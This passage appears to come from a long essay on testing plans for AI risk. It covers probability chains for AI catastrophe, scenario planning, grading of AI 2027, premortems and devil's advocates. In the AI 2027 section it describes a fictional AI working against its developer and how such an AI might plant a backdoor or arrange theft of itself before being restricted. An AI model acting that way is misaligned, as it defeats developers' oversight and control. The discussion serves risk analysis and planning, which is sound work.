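| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | none given | 70% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 2% |

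Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but they disagreed about almost every step. Wallace doubted that such systems would exist by 2070 and thought serious damage very likely if people built and deployed unsafe ones. The engineer expected the systems to exist, but thought that early warnings would lead people to prevent the damage. If they had stated only their totals, they would have seemed to agree. Their estimates for each step showed an important disagreement, because a rapid advance in AI should worry Wallace a lot and the engineer hardly at all.

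The last two rows allow a check on consistency. Good Judgment asked each superforecaster in its survey whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating the total directly. As a group they put the total at 1%, five times the product of their medians. The gap could reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also come from combining people's answers, even if each person was consistent. Suppose three forecasters each give 90% to a different one of three steps and 10% to the other two. Each of them gets a total of 0.9%, but the median for every step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 0.1%.

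Kokotajlo's gap is easier to interpret because all the numbers are his own. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection, and his stated total is 21 percentage points higher than the product of his probabilities for the six premises. If he meant the total to include routes outside those premises, both figures can be right. Otherwise, at least one of his numbers is wrong.

The superforecasters also gave 80% to Carlsmith's first premise but only 40% to artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by the same date. Carlsmith points out that the definitions differ, so the answers don't strictly conflict, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap. He lowered his own risk estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and he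 considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics.

### The outcome written as a chain looks unlikely

Disaster in Carlsmith's argument requires six things, so it is avoided if any one of them fails. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses a similar structure, with four barriers to the destruction of humanity: scientific limits on AI, a ban on research, AI goals that leave people alone, and oversight that catches dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. Two people whose estimates of each barrier's chance of failing differ by a factor of nine will therefore differ by a factor of more than 6,000 on the chance of destruction.

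The same arithmetic can make advanced AI itself look unlikely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional estimates and got a 0.4% chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The steps included developing the algorithms, making cheap robots, greatly expanding chip production, and avoiding five kinds of events that could derail progress. They gave each of these five a 70% to 95% chance of being avoided, but the chance of avoiding all five was only 38%.

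They conceded that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said they had chosen steps general enough to cover the alternative routes and had conditioned their probabilities, for instance by raising the risk of war in a world close to AGI. That answers two of Yudkowsky's complaints but not the one about middling numbers. A reader who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 has a 50% chance has to give the ten steps an average probability of 93%, and few people would feel justified in being that confident about chip factories and wars.

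If survival is treated as a chain of steps that must all succeed, disaster becomes the likely outcome. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasons this way in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argues that humanity will survive only if a leading organisation has a workable strategy and enough time, researchers foresee every lethal problem, and managers can tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

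Soares considers whether he has committed the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He accepts that his steps are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem would probably solve others. He concludes that the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, and that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of going well if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. Each step on its own then has a 36.5% chance of going well, and multiplying that figure by itself for all ten steps gives 0.004%. But the chance that all ten go well is about 6%, nearly all of it from the competent case (0.1 × 0.95¹⁰). A forecaster who correctly conditioned each step on the success of the earlier ones would give the first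 step 36.5%, the second 47%, the third 64% and the fifth 90%, because each success is evidence of competence.

Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks competence is unlikely, and he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19. A commenter noticed that Soares had assumed a rogue AI would defeat humanity, so his list omits the possibility that humanity survives because the AI loses.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about the facts as well as the framing, so rearranging the steps won't fully settle their disagreement. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Soares kept disaster as the outcome that requires every step to happen, but he used three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, and still got about 77%.

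### What a breakdown needs before it can test a plan

A planner should estimate the plan's overall chance of success before multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so that she can check the two answers against each other. For each step, she should also write down what she would have learned if the earlier steps had succeeded. If a plan needs a treaty and then inspections, she should estimate the chance of inspections assuming that rival governments have already agreed to something difficult. If her estimates are the same as they would be without the earlier steps, she probably hasn't conditioned on them.

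She also has to add the other routes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for extinction or permanent disempowerment by summing two paths:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over. The other two terms divide what happens next, so the second path covers cases where the first failure doesn't occur but another does. If all four are 50%, the first path gives 12.5% and the second adds 6.25%, so leaving out the second would understate the risk by a third. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that, in general, an analyst who drops outcomes outside the main chain is assuming that their probability is zero.

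*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding routes can mislead too. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. A planner who is reluctant to assign far-fetched routes a probability as low as 1% can therefore make nearly any plan look safe by listing enough of them.

The most demanding check is to repeat the exercise for the opposite outcome, starting with a fresh list of premises. Carlsmith's appendix contains a version about avoiding catastrophe, but it uses the same six premises with each percentage subtracted from 100, so it was bound to give 95%. Suppose a planner says her plan succeeds if five things go right, at 70% each, and gets 17%. She then decides that the plan would fail only if three safeguards all broke down, gives each breakdown 50%, and gets 12.5%. The plan must either succeed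 or fail, but her two answers add up to only 29%, so she has left out routes or understated conditional probabilities on at least one side and has to find the error. She should write both lists before multiplying either, because otherwise she can choose the second set of numbers to fit the first.

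## Writing scenarios of the future

Scenario planners describe several different futures and ask how a plan would do in each, whereas multiplying probabilities tests the plan only in the future the planner expects.

The method that Herman Kahn pioneered at RAND spread to business through the oil company Shell, which adopted it in the late 1960s. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Shell's handling of the 1973 oil crisis perhaps the most famous case of scenario analysis. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). But Shell's success is weak evidence for the method, because it is one company in one crisis and nobody knows how Shell would have done without scenarios.

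### Building the futures

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) defines scenarios as coherent and credible stories about different paths to different futures. They aren't predictions or preferences. Recalculating one forecast with oil at $20 and then at $40 a barrel doesn't produce two scenarios, because all the planner's other assumptions about the world stay the same.

Planners begin by listing forces that could change their surroundings, such as politics, technology and law. The European think tank CFG, which built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, started with 25 parameters that could shape how AI develops. Planners then choose the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, and work out how these might interact. In a common version, they pick two uncertainties with two settings each, which gives four futures. MIT Sloan Management Review's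 *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) describes the last step as testing how robust a strategy is across the resulting futures.

Suppose the two uncertainties are how far the leading AI company is ahead of its rivals, and whether governments can verify that nobody is secretly training a stronger model. The planners are considering two strategies:

| Future | Leading company pauses alone | Governments agree on a joint pause |
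|---|---|---|
| Long lead, verification works | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Long lead, no verification | Succeeds | Fails, because governments suspect cheating |
| Short lead, verification works | Fails, because rivals overtake | Succeeds |
| Short lead, no verification | Fails | Fails |

Testing both strategies against the four futures exposes an assumption that each strategy depends on, and a future for which the planners have no answer. But the planners discovered this only because of the two uncertainties they chose. If they had chosen economic growth and public opinion instead, both strategies might have succeeded in all four futures, and nobody would have noticed that one of them required a long lead.

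### Effects on confidence

Consultants sell scenarios as a remedy for overconfidence, but experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students give ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margins and market share. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they had become less sure. But he had no control group, as Phadnis and colleagues point out. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did have one, and found that psychology students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than the control group in forecasts of quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate.

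Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noted in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* that people had written their own scenarios in the studies where confidence fell, while researchers had supplied them in the studies where it rose. This may explain the different results. If so, an official who reads a published AI scenario may become more confident in her forecasts, while one who writes her own may become less confident. Lower confidence wouldn't necessarily make her forecasts more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues list Schoemaker's work among the studies in which scenarios made no difference to accuracy.

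Phadnis and colleagues studied the question outside the classroom. American transport agencies wanted advice on which roads, ports and rail lines to invest in for the next 30 years, so they invited company heads, planners and other experts to one-day workshops. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. Each group discussed its scenario, and its members then divided 100 points among the proposed investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful in that future. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and heard the other groups' verdicts.

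In the workshop that measured confidence most finely, average confidence was 81% both before and after the exercise, but 70% of the individual judgments changed. When experts changed their minds about an investment after working with a single scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time if the investment was useful in that scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it was wasteful. The experts were assigned scenarios at random, so their later views about the next 30 years depended partly on chance.

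Experts were least likely to change the judgments they had been certain of, revising 37% of them compared with 71% of judgments overall. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because someone who is already certain that an investment is good can't become more favourable to it. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reading a scenario will change assumptions that planners have stopped questioning.

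A third workshop had a more useful result. Its 27 experts chose among strategies that ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside. After they had seen several scenarios, the share of choices going to the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%. Flexibility makes sense for someone who doesn't know which future is coming, and choosing it doesn't require better forecasting. However, none of the workshops had a comparison group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

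### Writing a bad case and ignoring it

Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 81 students to describe how they would finish an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. If the worst cases had come true, their writers would have finished 0.7 days late on average. But these students predicted that they would really finish 1.4 days early, close to the 1.5 days predicted by students who had written best cases. In the end, 20% of the students missed the deadline, which none of them had predicted.

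In another experiment, students who wrote both a best-case and a worst-case story made much the same predictions about when they would finish as students who wrote nothing. Their worst cases would have been better predictions. These had them finishing 0.4 days early on average, while the best cases had them finishing 3 days early. They actually finished 0.7 days early.

The researchers then tested whether people ignore bad cases because they find them implausible. They asked 98 students to write about filing their tax returns. Those told to write a pessimistic story made of likely events predicted they would file 14 days before the deadline, and those who wrote a deliberately far-fetched one predicted 16. The difference was not significant. But 98 other students who read the stories took them seriously. Those who read an optimistic story expected its writer to file 22 days early, and those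 who read a pessimistic one expected 6.

A pessimistic scenario can change outsiders' forecasts for a plan, though apparently not the planner's own. The outsiders' forecasts were unreliable too. They were about a week too pessimistic after reading pessimistic stories and more than nine days too optimistic after reading optimistic ones.

These students were making predictions about tasks they largely controlled, and they may have ignored obstacles because they expected to overcome them. Newby-Clark and colleagues mention an earlier study in which imagining that Ford or Carter would win the 1976 election did change people's forecasts. The result therefore probably applies better to a laboratory staff's predictions of when they will finish their own safety work than to their predictions of what a rival government will do.

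### Why more stories make more futures look likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many possible futures for the Japanese economy and many ways Canada might break up, according to Econlib (2006). The exercise raised the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes to a total of more than 100%.

This seems to happen because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it. Suppose a strategist gives a 20% chance that a treaty on AI will collapse. She then estimates how likely each of four events is to end it first: a new president withdraws (10%), inspectors find a hidden data centre (15%), a company moves its work abroad (10%), or the parties fall out over what the treaty covers (10%). Each figure looks modest, but they add up to 45%, even though she has learned nothing new about the treaty.

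The effect also works in reverse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* cites an experiment in which hospitality managers divided probability among twelve possible causes of a problem and an "all other" category. When the researchers removed six of the causes, the probability assigned to those six should have moved into "all other", but very little of it did. Added detail increases the error, because each scenario links several events, and people who commit the conjunction error judge the linked story more likely than its parts.

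Schoemaker saw a benefit in this. He suggested that scenario planning works by using one set of biases to counteract another, such as overconfidence. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that her plan will work, and then writes three stories of failure that each seem 30% likely. Her figures total 180%. If she scales them down to total 100%, her estimate that the plan will work falls to 50%. With six such stories, it would fall to 33%.

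She has no new evidence in either case, so the new figure is an improvement only if she was overconfident by about the size of the change. If she had good grounds for 90%, the exercise has made her forecast worse. She could also raise the figure by splitting success into several attractive stories and leaving failure as a single item.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues later tested scenario training by scoring people's forecasts against real events. For the first year of the Good Judgment Project, they randomly assigned forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees, and warned them not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%.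 The probability course taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. Among people working alone, forecasts from a question's first week had average Brier scores of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. The researchers dropped the scenario course in the second year. The course combined several lessons, so the result doesn't show whether imagining futures or the warning about probability totals helped. The questions stayed open for only about 100 days on average, so the result may not apply to forecasts of events decades away.

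### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Unlike Shell's kind of scenario, it follows a single course of events, with dates and numbers, from 2025 through 2027. A fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and during 2027 its systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The story splits when the company finds evidence that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against it. In the "race" ending the company carries on and AI takes over, while in the "slowdown" ending it restricts Agent-4 and people stay in control.

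Both endings follow from the same fast technical progress. A strategist whose plan requires ten years of slow progress will see it fail in either ending, but neither ending tests the assumption that progress will be fast, which other plans depend on.

The detail did let a reader find a weak point in the hopeful ending. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, and the reader asked why it would wait while a committee debated whether to restrict it, when it could have planted a backdoor beforehand or let a competitor steal it. One of the writers called this the best objection they had received and suggested ways the story might still make sense, but left it unchanged. He added that nobody had made these moves in the group's tabletop exercise. If the scenario had said only that the company catches a dangerous AI and restrains it, the assumption that the AI does nothing in the meantime would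 have been much harder to spot.

### Grading the dated predictions

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table gives three of those measures, and a prediction about the size of the leader's advantage:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% | 74.5% |
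| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | By October |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the graders' choice to give each category of prediction equal weight. The 15 individual predictions have a higher average, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The graders had a sensible reason not to let computing power dominate, but their score would have been more convincing if the scoring rule had been published with the scenario.

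They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but this is weaker evidence because they were grading their own work. They admitted that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. They also counted the prediction that developers would update models "frequently" as correct, though one reader had taken it to mean every day or week and marked it down to a B or B-minus.

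The AI Futures Project (2026) comments that one grade was arguably too harsh. The group had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. It lowered that estimate after a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools. The lower starting point made the later figures look behind schedule, even though there had been real progress during the year.

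The graders then estimated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, the events it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How the group's forecasts moved

The group's timelines got longer during 2025 and then shorter during 2026. The table shows forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. Partway down the table, the milestone changes from AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers to AI that it would rather keep than the best human researchers.

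| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for Lifland, from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly and acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method. That method extrapolated from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to full automation.

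The large change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

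All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that other forecasters have changed their minds in similar ways and that many people are sceptical.

In February, the scenario's writers found that it had predicted progress too fast. By November, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress more than the scenario had predicted for that date, which is one of its central measures. This doesn't yet vindicate the scenario, since its decisive events lie in 2027 and METR's range covers very different rates of progress. But the February dates depended on progress staying at 65% of the scenario's pace or slower, so a strategist who relied on the February grade to plan for 2029 would have been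 making an optimistic assumption by the group's own later estimate.

### Checkable detail and persuasive detail

The AI Futures Project defends detailed scenarios because they let forecasters learn from events in a way that vaguer forecasts don't. It writes a concrete course of events, then compares it with what happens and adjusts the forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for a more precise one with milestones along the way.

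An earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, also impressed readers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that someone who missed the scenario's date could mistake it for a garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. That is a generous reader's impression, though, and is much harder to check than a revenue figure.

Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true as written. Readers can easily forget this when a story has a year in its title. In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had to correct press reports and explain that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

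I would put the line at whether events can contradict a detail before anyone has to rely on it.

The revenue and benchmark figures in *AI 2027* meet that standard. The claims that matter most for policy, such as those about whether a company would notice that its AI was working against it, concern events near the end of the story, and a strategist can't wait to see whether they happen. Accurate revenue figures for 2025 are very little evidence for those claims but may still lead readers to trust them.

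### When a scenario can count against a plan

A set of scenarios tests a strategy only if the strategy fails in at least one of them. If it succeeds in all of them, it may be robust, or the planners may have chosen futures that suit it, and they can't tell which from the exercise. The freight workshops guarded against this by requiring every expert to veto at least one investment. A planner with a single strategy can do something similar by picking an assumption the strategy depends on and writing a future in which it is false. For the company that plans to pause alone, that is a future in which its lead is a few weeks.

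The planner then has to change the strategy, decide what she would do if that future began to appear, or say openly that she accepts the risk. The students readily ignored their own worst cases, so someone else should judge how the strategy would do in the bad future. That person should also estimate how likely that future is, since outsiders can take a gloomy story too seriously.

Scenarios do not test a plan when planners choose them after settling on it and vary only things it can survive. Such scenarios can still be very persuasive. *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects* (Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) examines teams that present best-case and worst-case cash flows when they pitch a project. Decision-makers had more confidence in a team's expertise when the two cases were close together. An AI laboratory could get the same benefit by testing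 its safety plan against superintelligence arriving in 2032, 2034 and 2036. If the plan needs five years of research, all three dates leave enough time, and the presentation would look thorough even though it omits a 2027 arrival, for which the plan would fail.

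## Attacking a plan: premortems, devil's advocates and red teams

A planner who picks her own scenarios can leave out the one that would make her plan fail, so some organisations assign someone to look for it. They use premortems, red teams and devil's advocates (people told to argue against a plan).

### Supposing that the plan has failed

In the exercise described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave unsaid for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one new reason until the list is complete. The project manager then looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

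Klein gives the example of a team building algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

Premortems work best in cases like this one, where someone in the room knew a fact that contradicted the plan and the exercise gave him an excuse to bring it up. A premortem can only produce guesses about facts that nobody in the room knows, and these include many of the facts that matter most about superintelligence.

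Klein also claims that people become 30% better at identifying the right reasons for an outcome when they imagine it has already happened, citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study gave about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers didn't assess how good those reasons were. The extra reasons may be worthless. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, repeats the mistake by reporting the 30% as a gain in accuracy.

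The 1989 study does support one detail of the procedure, announcing the failure as certain. Whether people took an event as certain mattered more than whether they placed it in the past or the future. When they took it as certain, they gave longer explanations and drew more on specific episodes. A leader who softens the announcement to "suppose this might fail" probably loses this effect.

### Lower confidence and better judgment

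Klein later tested the premortem with Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. According to their abstract in the *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* from ISCRAM's 2010 conference on crisis management, 178 people evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem. Others critiqued the plan, listed pros and cons, or listed only cons, and a control group did none of these. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than any other method. According to Collins, the drop was about twice as large as the drop from listing pros and cons or only cons.

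The experiment measured people's confidence in a plan that was never tested in an epidemic, so it can't show whether the lower figures were better. A premortem also assumes that the plan has failed, so it shows how people think it would fail, not how likely failure is. Suppose a strategist decides that if a treaty failed, there is a 60% chance that inspections would be the cause. Inspections are then a 12% risk if she gives the treaty a 20% chance of failing, and a 48% risk if she gives it an 80% chance. The exercise gives her no way to tell which estimate is right, though after half an hour of picturing failure the higher one may feel more natural.

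An invented example shows how a general drop in confidence would affect expected Brier scores, where lower is better. A planner is 80% confident in each of two plans, and a premortem lowers her confidence to 60% in both.

| Plan | Real chance of success | Score at 80% | Score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Weak | 40% | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Her average score improves from 0.28 to 0.24 because she was overconfident on the whole. But she is now wrong about the sound plan, and she still can't tell the sound plan from the flawed one. To show that premortems improve judgment, an experimenter would have to give people a sound plan and a flawed one and see whether their confidence fell further for the flawed one.

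Confidence also rebounded after the participants suggested improvements to the flu plan, and it rose most in the premortem group. That is reasonable if the improvements dealt with the problems. If they didn't, the planners have regained much of their optimism and can also cite the premortem as evidence that the plan is sound.

Later experiments replicated the main effect. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group premortems lowered confidence no more than individual ones, though a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

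Both plans came from somebody else. People seem to treat their own plans differently, since the students who wrote gloomy stories about their own assignments then ignored those stories. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, studied 2,345 people predicting basketball and fantasy football results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But the people who did it tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they did no more than the others to improve their results.

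That pattern is discouraging for anyone running a premortem at an AI laboratory. The staff could list causes like "a rival raced ahead" and "the government was too slow" without naming one decision of their own. The leader can insist that each person also write down a failure that someone in the room caused, which at least gets the staff's own decisions on the list.

A few studies have checked the output of a premortem against an external standard. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins describes, randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a historical case, so the experimenters knew what had gone wrong. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used found that the premortem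 teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams also named more of the unexpected problems that had actually occurred. There can't have been many more than 25 teams, and brainstorming is a fairly weak method to compare against. Still, this result is much better evidence for premortems than any fall in participants' confidence.

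In another experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used a standard military method, and took no longer. These exercises were short and had quick results, and nobody has a comparable record for plans that take ten years.

### Premortems without a record

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, applied the technique to American defence strategies. Miller had earlier led an outside red team that reviewed about two dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and he reports that the reviewers and sponsors learned something new from every premortem.

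A perfect record of that kind is hard to interpret, since a premortem on an excellent plan would also turn up something new. It would help to know which problems the teams named, which the sponsors fixed and which later occurred, but Miller and Rosenblum held their premortems quietly, in trusted groups, and kept no written record. They did so because an official who opposed a strategy could tell the secretary of defence that an hour's work had found a dozen major flaws in it. The list might also leak to the press or Congress, or cautious participants might use it to water the plan down until it had no risks and no benefits.

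AI companies, and probably their lawyers, have similar worries. But if a premortem is kept secret, nobody, including the planners, can check three years later whether they identified the problem that mattered. Sealing a dated list of the problems they raised would allow that check and avoid most of the embarrassment.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate has a narrower task. Once the group reaches a preliminary view, the leader picks someone to argue against it, whatever that person privately thinks, and the others have to answer. This can expose a weak argument or a contradiction between two of the group's beliefs. It brings in outside facts only if the advocate happens to know them, and everyone knows that the advocate may not believe the objections.

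The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent much of her career studying whether it matters that a dissenter is sincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a dissenter who sincerely held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first agreed with the position he was told to argue and that the second disagreed with it, but didn't know the third's own view. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. An earlier study found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed.

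The advocate who believed his own case did no better, which is a little surprising. Sincerity may no longer come across once the leader has assigned the role. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that the jolt comes from meeting a person who believes something very different. She thinks even a dissenter who is wrong frees other people to think.

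However, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. This is compatible with Nemeth's result, because Schwenk compared the advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth compared the advocate with a real dissenter. Together, the results suggest that an assigned critic seems to be better than none but worse than a real dissenter.

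Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may also work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment on persisting with a losing course of action. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. Some groups agreed at the outset and some didn't, and some had a devil's advocate. Groups that began with a real disagreement and also had an advocate put less further money into a losing option. Perhaps the formal role gave the person who already disagreed permission to keep objecting.

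This evidence suggests that an AI company testing its safety plan would learn more from inviting one of the many people who think the plan is hopeless than from asking an employee to play the sceptic for an afternoon. The meeting would be less pleasant, however. If no sincere opponent is available, the closest substitute Nemeth offers is a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After its staff decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then defend the document under questioning.

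### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to get the benefit of an opponent by having analysts fill in a table. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst lists the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence *against* it. The aim is to stop her from collecting support for her favourite. American and British government handbooks for analysts both recommend the method.

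A strategist could easily use ACH, which looks rigorous, to check a belief that her plan requires. But Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, noted that there was little evidence that such techniques work. The table leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. As they point out, ACH can therefore depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, when the starting probabilities are far from equal.

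Suppose a rival laboratory stops publishing. The strategist thinks there is a 90% chance that it has merely changed its publicity policy and a 10% chance that it is hiding a breakthrough. She then finds two independent clues, each of which has a 60% chance of appearing if there is a breakthrough and a 40% chance if there isn't. In her table, both clues count against the dull explanation and neither counts against the exciting one, so the breakthrough wins. By Bayes' theorem the dull explanation is still 80% likely:

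0.9 × 0.4² ÷ (0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6²) = 0.8

Real analysts had similar trouble. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to analysts from one cohort, some newly trained in ACH and others not trained in it. The analysts using ACH gave less coherent probabilities and were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Dhami and colleagues later examined how the fifty analysts had worked through the problem and found that those using ACH were less likely to take the starting probabilities into account. In a separate 2019 experiment, Whitesmith found that ACH didn't reduce confirmation bias, the problem it was designed to fix.

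The experiments used tidy problems with numerical answers, and ACH may do better when the main danger is overlooking an explanation. But the people who recommend it should have to show that it works, because a completed table is very reassuring to whoever has to sign off the plan, and the experiments so far give little reason for that confidence.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Miller learned the premortem from Paul Van Riper, a retired lieutenant general in the US Marines who is better known for commanding the red team in Millennium Challenge 2002. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise that summer, at a cost of about $250 million, to test new ideas about fast, heavily networked warfare. Some 13,500 people took part in live manoeuvres and computer simulations.

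The American side, Blue, sent an ultimatum. Van Riper assumed an attack was coming and struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, so Blue had no radio traffic to intercept, and attacked the fleet with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the simulation, much of the fleet sank, including an aircraft carrier.

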